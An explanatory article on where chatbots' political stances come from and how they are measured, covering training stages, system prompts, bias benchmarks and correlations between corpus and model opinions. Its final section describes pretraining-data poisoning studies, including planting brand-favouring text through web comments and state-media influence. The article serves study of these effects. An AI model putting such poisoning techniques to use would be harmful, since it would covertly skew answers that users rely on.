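# Explaining and controlling a chatbot's opinions: what developers can trace to training and what they can change afterwards

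## How a chatbot comes to state an opinion, and how the opinion is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People ask them about abortion, immigration and taxes, and the answers sometimes favour one side. A model's *stance* on a contested question is the position its answers consistently take when the question is reworded and repeated. The term describes a pattern in what the program writes and doesn't imply belief or sincerity.

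A chatbot's stance may come partly from the text on which the developer trained the model, partly from the later training that turned the model into an assistant, and partly from instructions and documents that the model receives with the user's question. Explaining or changing a stance requires knowing what happens between the training text and the answer, and measuring the stance well enough to be sure it exists.

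### From training text to answer

When a user asks a chatbot "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?", software first splits the question into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the network's *weights*, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of weights, and no single weight encodes a view on taxation.

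What the model learns about the tax debate comes mostly from *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. For each token, the training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01. The text includes editorials, economics papers, party platforms and forum arguments about taxing the rich. Training on it leaves *learned associations* in the weights, regularities that make some continuations more likely in some contexts. For example, "rise" is a likely next word after "As a trade unionist, I think taxes on the wealthy should", but it is less likely after the opening of a pamphlet from a free-market institute.

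Developers call the result of this stage the *base model*. It has no settled opinion on the tax question, because it continues whatever kind of document it is given. If the prompt is only the question, it may well produce more survey questions. The mix of training text still matters when the prompt doesn't establish the speaker's politics, because the model then tends to write whatever that text associates with that sort of passage. Left-leaning documents predominate in the open training sets that researchers have sorted by political leaning.

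*Post-training* is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect example conversations with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers, using the same loss as before. If the example answers about taxes give a paragraph to each side, or end in a brisk recommendation, the model learns to do the same and may carry the habit over to gun control.

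In *preference optimisation*, people or other models compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A common way to use these comparisons is to assign each answer a score r such that the probability of A beating B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, it wins about 73% of the time. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can change the model's answer about taxes even if the raters have no interest in taxes. For example, if they like answers that cite research, and the research the model tends to cite mostly supports a tax increase, training also makes the model more likely to support one.

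In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the *reward signal*, can come from a model trained on human comparisons of answers, an automatic check, or another language model applying a rubric. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding answers that fit a list of written character traits, including the aim that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

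A political reward can be more explicit. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to place each answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The score for balance is highest at the midpoint, 3, and the training program multiplies it by a score for helpfulness. Multiplying keeps the reward small when either score is small, whereas adding could give a decent reward to a perfectly balanced but unhelpful answer.

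The weights stay fixed after post-training, but the model's answers still depend on the text it is given. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's message and can change without retraining. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the Claude.ai system prompt adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation. Programmers who use the same model through its API, the interface for sending it text from their own software, can write different instructions or none. Companies often cite this difference when they dispute a test.

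If a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds also become part of the model's input and shift the probabilities of what follows. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of test questions about the 2026 midterms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%, so search results influence most of their answers to that kind of question. The sources can differ sharply between products. In an election test by Convovo, a research and design studio, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

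A user's earlier conversations can also affect the opinions a chatbot states. ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts from those conversations into new ones, but most audits run without it. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field test by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, addressed this gap. In the last days before the midterms, 160 American users asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Since each user is compared with themselves, a consistent difference between the two settings points to memory rather than the weights.

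Then the program draws the answer from the probabilities, a step called *sampling*, so the same question can bring different answers on different tries. A setting named temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The program divides each token's raw score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose the opinion depends on whether the next token is "should" or "could", and the raw score for "should" is one point higher. The odds in favour of "should" are about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the program picks "should" every time. A low temperature can therefore make a faint preference in the weights look like a firm conviction.

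### Four kinds of explanation

A model may argue for higher taxes on the wealthy because of its training data, a stage of its training, an instruction in the input, or an internal computation. An internal computation here means something in the *activations*, the lists of numbers that the network's layers produce while processing text. These four explanations may all be correct, and each has its own test.

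| The explanation names | For the tax answer it might run | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A set of documents argued for taxing wealth | Train again without them and ask again |
| A training stage | Raters favoured answers that recommend an increase | Compare the model before and after that stage |
| An internal computation | Certain activations push the text towards "rise" | Alter those activations while the model writes |
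| An instruction | The system prompt demands a definite answer | Remove the line and ask again |

These replies can all be true. Raters may have strengthened an association that the model learned in pretraining, the association has to operate through some computation, and an instruction to be decisive may lead the model to express it. But the tests require very different amounts of work and access. Removing a line from a prompt takes a minute. Comparing training stages requires copies of the model from before and after the stage, which researchers have for open models such as Llama 3.1 but outsiders don't have for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Nobody retrains a commercial model to explain a single answer by checking the effect of one batch of documents.

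Confusing the four leads developers to choose the wrong fix. For example, filtering left-leaning documents out of the training text may change nothing if the raters were responsible for the chatbot's opinion.

### Asking for agreement

The simplest way to measure a model's stance is to show it a statement and ask whether it agrees. Political quizzes written for people, such as the Political Compass, work this way. The answers are easy to count, but they can easily mislead because some models tend to agree with whatever they are shown.

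In a made-up example, a tester shows a model the statement "Taxes on the wealthy should rise" ten times, counting +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The model agrees eight times and disagrees twice, an average of +0.6. The tester then shows it the negation, "Taxes on the wealthy should not rise", ten times. The model agrees seven times and disagrees three times, an average of +0.4. A model that truly favoured the increase would have rejected the negation, so the first average alone does not establish a clear stance in favour.

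To separate the two tendencies, treat each average as the sum of a stance s and a habit of agreeing b. The stance changes sign when the statement does and the habit doesn't, so the first average equals s + b and the second equals −s + b. Then

- s = (0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.1
- b = (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5

Nearly all of the model's apparent view on taxes came from its habit of agreeing. With ten samples per sentence, the standard error of s is about 0.19, so the tester cannot distinguish the remaining 0.1 from zero. If the model had scored +0.6 on the statement and −0.6 on the negation, its stance would have been 0.6 and its habit of agreeing would have been zero.

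Negation catches only one kind of artefact, and wording can produce another. "Should the rich pay their fair share?" and "Should the government take more from high earners?" are about roughly the same policy but invite different answers. A careful tester therefore uses several paraphrases, samples each of them repeatedly and reports the spread along with the average. Even then, a score near zero is ambiguous, because the model may refuse, give both sides, or argue for the tax increase on half the tries and against it on the other half.

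A deeper objection to quizzes is that forcing a choice can itself produce a lean. Hardly anyone using a chatbot demands that it "agree" or "disagree", and a model that would otherwise present both sides has to pick one, so even a slight tilt is recorded as a definite position. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI criticizes multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow part of everyday use. When researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

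### Open answers and the Washington Post test

Forced choice does not fully explain the lean, because readers also perceive it when models answer in their own words. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran the largest test of this kind. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans judge the written answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

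Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 judges, who compared anonymised answers head to head. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant. The judges rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Adding a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people, especially Republicans, perceived.

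This design measures how the American public perceived a chatbot's answers in 2025. An answer that sounds left-leaning in Ohio might sound centrist in Toronto. American perceptions may be the right measure for a company that wants Americans of both parties to trust its product, but researchers can learn less from them about what the model wrote.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, *Washington Post* reporter Schaul (2026) looked at the content of the answers instead. In June 2026, Schaul put the questions from the Westwood study to six models through their APIs, with a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check that the answers were stable, the *Post* also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI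 model sort the results. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often chatbots gave only left-leaning arguments. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, did so in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. The right-wing platform Gab markets Arya as conservative. Gemini gave both sides in the remaining 93% of its answers.

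The percentages fit a set of only 30 questions, so the 3.3-point gap between Claude and Grok is a single question. In the answers that were not left-only, Claude always presented both sides, while Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test. The left-only share therefore doesn't show whether a model is often balanced or takes sides in both directions.

GPT-5.5 mostly argued for one side even though it didn't have to choose, so forced choice cannot be the only source of the lean. The thirty-word limit also discourages balance, because it leaves barely enough room for one position and a reason. It doesn't rule balance out, since Gemini gave two positions with reasons under the same limit. Anthropic objected at the time that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its results.

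A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, took the constraints away one after another. With the Post's own prompt the results came out close to the Post's. Then the share of left-only answers fell:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
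| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row is the most debatable because it changes the questions as well as the format. It keeps only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One question this excludes is whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini gave an argument in favour, but most conservatives would also reject conquest, so a model that argues against it isn't showing much of a lean.

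The other rows are harder to dismiss, because an instruction with no political content, such as a word limit, moved the result by tens of points. The replication traced part of the effect to the line "Do not give the essay a title", apparently because the word "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side, though the differences there were within the margin of error.

Some lean remained in the unconstrained answers. When judge models examined them more closely, on the questions that were kept, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, though only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's failed to treat the right-leaning arguments substantively. The post is openly polemical, and its judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models it tested. But its author published the code and data, and the main judge matched the Post's own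 labels in 178 of 180 cases. On this evidence, the short format produced most of the one-sidedness that made the headlines, but not the whole lean, at least in GPT-5.5.

Whether a chatbot appears to lean left or right depends on the test as much as on the chatbot. In a forced-choice test, Convovo told Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, Bot Mutiny reports. In the Post test, both had leaned left. Convovo used a different version of Grok, asked about candidates instead of policies, and let the models search the web, so we can't tell which of these changes reversed Grok's result. In another test, with more than 3,100 questions about the news, biased answers from Grok leaned mostly right and those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly left, according to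 The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Using a single left-right scale may be part of the trouble. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (*Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026) found that closed commercial models score markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models with public weights, and they argue that one axis is not enough to describe any of them. A model could be progressive on gender but centrist on taxes, and a single average would describe neither position accurately.

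### What the developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic run their own political-bias evaluations. Their scores are hard to compare with the Post's, or with each other, because the two companies define bias differently.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of the question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. The models' answers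 were least neutral on the charged liberal questions.

The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. That estimate covers everything people use ChatGPT for, including recipes and spreadsheets, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about the tax question. The evaluation also doesn't cover answers that draw on web search.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay in favour of one party's healthcare policy and an essay in favour of the other's. The main score, *even-handedness*, measures whether the model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Separate scores record refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 97% on even-handedness,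 Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, which makes the ranking less reliable. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which raises a concern about bias because Claude was among the models being graded. Anthropic compared its grades with GPT-5's, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. When the two models disagreed, Claude seemed to put more weight on whether both answers were comparable in substance and quality of presentation, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

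A 95% score from Anthropic and a 43% left-only share from the Post can both be accurate, even for the same model, because the tests measure different behavior. A model that began every answer on taxes with "I think they should rise" and then helped supporters and opponents equally well would lose marks under OpenAI's rubric for voicing a personal opinion, but its even-handedness score from Anthropic might barely change. Anthropic's paired prompts are designed to detect a model that never offers an opinion but writes rich essays for one side and thin ones for the other. A grader who sees one requested essay at a time could easily miss that difference.

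Phan and colleagues take the paired approach further and define bias without reference to stance. In their view, a model can express a strong opinion without being biased if it applies the same standards to everyone. It is biased if it adds caveats or scrutiny for only one side. In their opening example, GPT-5.5 writes a sweeping critique of Christianity on request but, given the same request about Islam, declines to write a "blanket attack" and offers careful distinctions. GPT-5.5 also scored every model's pairs for consistent rhetoric, including its own, though the models ranked in the same order under other judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, which is nearly the same, although the two were at opposite ends of the Post's ranking. A model can therefore give both sides of every question, as Gemini does, and still treat the sides quite differently across questions.

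### Why answers do not reveal their cause

Suppose three models argue for higher taxes on the wealthy with the same probability, for every wording a tester tries. One acquired the tendency from its pretraining text, another from its raters, and the third from a hidden line in its system prompt. Any test based only on the answers will give the same result for all three. Asking more questions or coding the answers more carefully won't help, because the models differ in histories and inputs that the tester cannot see.

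The Post found that Grok 4.3 often argues from the left despite its marketing, and The Decoder suggests that the model probably learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs. Grok also took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, matching Elon Musk's public views, which The Decoder reads as a sign that someone intervened on purpose. Both explanations are plausible, but the answers on trans rights could have come from fine-tuning examples, a rubric for raters, a line in a prompt or many posts from X in the training text, and only some of those would be deliberate.

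The LessWrong replication proposes seven causes for the leftward lean of the mainstream models. They include deference to expert consensus, training text from countries where American conservatism is unusual, the values that go with being helpful and harmless, and a side effect of training against bigotry, which often appears next to ordinary conservative views on the open web. Some of the causes concern data and others post-training. Any of them would produce roughly the answers that the Post collected.

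A tester can learn how part of the input affects a chatbot's answers by changing that part and asking again, for example by removing a word limit or switching off memory. Outsiders can do this only for the parts of the input they can change. To investigate other causes, an investigator needs the training text, copies of the model from different stages of training, or the weights.

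## Comparing the opinions in the training data with the model's own

A developer who suspects that a chatbot's stance came from its pretraining text can start by measuring that text's political leaning. The pretraining data of even a small open model can be terabytes in size, too much for anyone to read, so researchers sample documents from the *corpus*, the whole body of text used in one stage of training. They label each document's political leaning, score the sample on a list of policy issues, score the model on the same issues, and check whether the two sets of scores are correlated.

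*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is such a survey. The revised version covers three open models with about 7 to 12 billion weights, Pythia-12B, Falcon2-11B and OLMo 3 7B. Their developers published the training text, while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not. The three pretraining datasets don't overlap, so a lean that appears in all of them can't come from one shared dataset.

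### How the survey works

The researchers drew about 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3, OLMo's main pretraining corpus, and about 200,000 from most of the others. They excluded code, mathematics and documents that weren't in English.

Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider its vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), its agreement with party positions, and what it emphasised or omitted. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document counted for that side. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label was used.

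| Corpus | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
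| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents make up about 5.4% of the pretraining data on average and about 2.5% of the post-training data, but those in the post-training data lean more heavily to one side.

These ratios don't apply to individual issues. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing come up often in the left-leaning documents, while taxation, markets, gun laws and Christianity come up more in the right-leaning ones. A corpus with twice as many left-leaning documents doesn't necessarily contain twice as many arguments for taxing the rich.

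The labels are also imperfect. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, the two classifiers together found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 partisan documents from OLMo's pretraining data, they found 81% and 89%, respectively. Since they miss a larger share of left-leaning documents, the true ratios may be higher than those in the table.

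False alarms are harder to assess. The classifiers labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as partisan. Their error rate must be lower on Dolma 3, since they labelled only about 6% of it as partisan. But nearly all of Dolma 3 is neutral, so if they mislabelled just 2% of its neutral documents, nearly a third of the documents labelled partisan would be mistakes.

Ceron and colleagues also checked where the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from 94 well-known American news outlets, depending on the corpus. This is weaker support than it seems, because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. A corpus with the same number of articles from every outlet would already reach 79%.

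To get from leaning to stance, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies: expanded social welfare, expanded environmental protection, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, a liberal economic policy (free markets and deregulation), a restrictive financial policy (budget cuts and spending restraint), restrictive migration, and law and order. The corpus's score on each policy is

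(support − oppose) / (support + oppose)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 397 documents supported a liberal economic policy and 1,153 opposed it. The score is (397 − 1,153) / (397 + 1,153) = −0.49, a clear lean against free markets. On restrictive migration, 234 documents were in favor and 280 opposed, which gives −0.09, close to an even split. The formula ignores neutral documents and the total number of documents. Three supporting documents and one opposing document give the same score as three million and one million, though a model would probably learn more from the millions.

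Two people labelled 200 documents by hand to test this step. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.655. It was highest on environmental protection, at 0.887, and lowest on financial policy, at 0.483. Measured against their labels, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 78% precision (the share of its labels that were right) and 84% recall (the share of the right labels that it found). Its precision was lowest on law and order, at 69%. These scores can't be exact, because people don't always agree on what stance a document takes.

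The researchers then gave each model 239 statements from websites that match European voters with parties. Agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week, for example, counts as support for social welfare. Every statement came in six wordings, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, which should offset much of a model's tendency to agree. The researchers combined these wordings with 12 sets of instructions and sampled each combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. The average for each policy again runs from −1 to 1.

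Last comes the comparison. If x stands for the corpus's eight scores and y for the model's, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 when the eight points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

| Model | Corpus | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
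| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | SFT mix | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference optimisation | DPO mix | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final version | DPO mix | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The mean correlation is 0.88, which is very high for social data. But five of the seven pairs involve OLMo 3, so the mean is weaker evidence about the other two models. Pythia often failed to give a usable answer, and its correlation isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

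### How much the correlation proves

The confidence intervals are so wide because each correlation is based on eight points. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert back. For Falcon2, z is 1.38 and the margin with n = 8 is 0.88, which gives the published interval of 0.46 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

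The choice of policies creates a bigger problem. Supporting four of them (welfare, environment, liberal society and open foreign policy) is a left-leaning position, and supporting the other four is a right-leaning one. If a corpus and a model both lean left, they will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. That alone produces a high correlation, even if the model learned nothing about any particular issue from the corpus.

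Based on the published counts, a model that leaned left by the same amount on every policy, scoring +0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the others, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that a model and its corpus lean the same way. A sharper test would flip the signs on four of the policies, so that a positive score always means left, and then check whether the model leans furthest where its corpus does. There is a hint that it might, because law and order has one of the weakest stances in most of the corpora and in most of the models.

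The method also can't distinguish one corpus from another. The scores of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Together with Falcon2's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, this means that Falcon2's correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon2 never trained on the Pile. An investigator who used the wrong corpus would therefore have gotten almost the same result.

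This similarity is not very surprising, since all of these datasets draw heavily on the public web. On some issues, such as foreign and economic policy, curation seems to change how strongly a dataset leans more than which way it leans. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal" and leave open whether changing the data would change the models.

An earlier study used more data points and had the same difficulty. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared the opinions of eight models with those in five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. They searched the corpora for keywords related to each case. For one case, they used "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the parties' names, and found 206 documents in Dolma, the predecessor of OLMo 3's corpus. Llama 3 70B rated each document's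 support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5. The models then answered a two-choice question about each case 30 times. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had answered the same questions in an existing survey.

The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with the opinions in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. The same formula as before gives an interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.80 for the higher figure, so 32 cases reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. At r = 0.63, a straight-line prediction from the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers across cases.

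The opinions of six of the eight models correlated significantly with those in Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, three large web corpora, whether or not the models had been trained on them. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has never disclosed. The finding is consistent with models absorbing the lean of the web, but it is equally consistent with any other process that gives models and web text the same lean, such as the use of raters whose views are similar to those of people who write online.

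Xu and colleagues also show that a ranking of correlations can easily mislead. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its training data, and at 0.48 with the Democrats in the survey. The Williams test found no significant difference between the two correlations, so these figures don't show that the model resembles its data more than it resembles Democrats. The test accounts for the fact that both correlations use the same model answers, which links their errors.

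### Changing the text and training again

To test whether training text causes a model's stance, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. Retraining a commercial model is impractical, so they use small models or add a short extra round of training to an existing one.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, made this comparison with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models from 2019. They assembled left, centre and right corpora from news sites and another three from the discussion site Reddit, all about the same size. They continued pretraining each model on each corpus separately, then tested the resulting models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which scores answers from −10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale.

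The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Since each version of a model started from the same weights, the text is the likely cause. The biggest change came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 (moderately conservative) to −3.03 (moderately liberal). Most changes were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Extra rounds of training and more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to either extreme.

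RoBERTa answered by filling in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", so some of the shift could reflect a change in its tendency to agree with any statement. Both models are also far smaller and simpler than a modern chatbot, so the study is best read as an early demonstration that partisan text can shift a model at all.

A much larger experiment concerns the Chinese government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Every version then went through the same standard post-training in English.

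The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and checked how often its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the scripted articles had no effect, the figure would be 50%. After training on just 6,400 of them, it was almost 80%. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it is, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

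Because all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, some of the change comes from training on Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with unscripted news about the same events, so their particular content or phrasing must have contributed. The percentage measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more, so 80% could include many slight differences.

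To connect this experiment to real training data, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, for long stretches of text from government-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would leave most of this material in the corpus.

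This kind of matching identifies copied text, which is firmer evidence than a classifier's label of a page as left-leaning. It also allows a limited test of closed models. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media when given the first ten words. The phrases they completed were probably in their training data.

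The remaining evidence about commercial models is indirect. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the split was about even. An audit covering 37 other countries, each home to most speakers of its language, found that the less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its language tended to be. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of state media, because text by ordinary people in those countries could differ from English text in the same way without any government script. The Llama experiment does isolate that effect, but for one model under artificial conditions. Its extra training concentrated scripted news at the end of pretraining, whereas in a commercial model's training data such articles are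 scattered among billions of other pages.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closer to those conditions by training models from scratch on data with traces of planted text. The planted text compared Citroën with Renault, Boeing with Airbus, and Pfizer with Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one brand, mixed 40 of them into ordinary web text from Dolma 3, and kept 20 for testing. They tested whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

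Their largest model had 1.3 billion weights. Without planted text, it preferred the promoted brand 52.5% of the time, so it was almost indifferent. The planted text changed this considerably, but most of the change disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples:

| Share of pretraining tokens planted | Shift in the base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
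| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The 1.3B model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, the length of a few novels. Planting a hundred times as much text produced less than twice the shift in the base model. The number of political documents in a corpus may therefore be a poor guide to the size of their effect, though Graf and colleagues repeated the same few exchanges many times, which doesn't happen with ordinary political writing.

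The effect after fine-tuning was also weaker in larger models. The smallest, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the base model's shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. These results may not apply to commercial chatbots, which have hundreds of billions of weights and far more elaborate post-training.

Outsiders could plausibly get such text into a corpus through website comments. The researchers estimated that 3.4% of web pages have comments, that text extraction keeps 71.9% of the comments planted there, and that 5.5% of those pages pass the filters developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so websites with good spam protection would lower the figure.

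The Chinese news experiment and the brand experiment seem to conflict on whether post-training erases what a model learned earlier. Llama still favoured the Chinese government after post-training, while the brand preferences mostly faded. Llama's post-training was in English and the test questions were in Chinese, so the later training may have barely changed the relevant associations. The scripted news also came at the end of pretraining, in concentrated form, and the model was ten times larger than the one in the brand experiment. Any of these could explain the difference, and separating their effects requires comparing models stage by stage.

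A model's opinions about brands are probably also easier to influence than its political opinions. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault on rural roads, so a few planted exchanges have little other text to compete with. On taxes or abortion, the training data already contains a great deal of text from both sides. Feng and colleagues did study real politics, but they trained finished models on additional text and didn't rebalance the text from which those models first learned.

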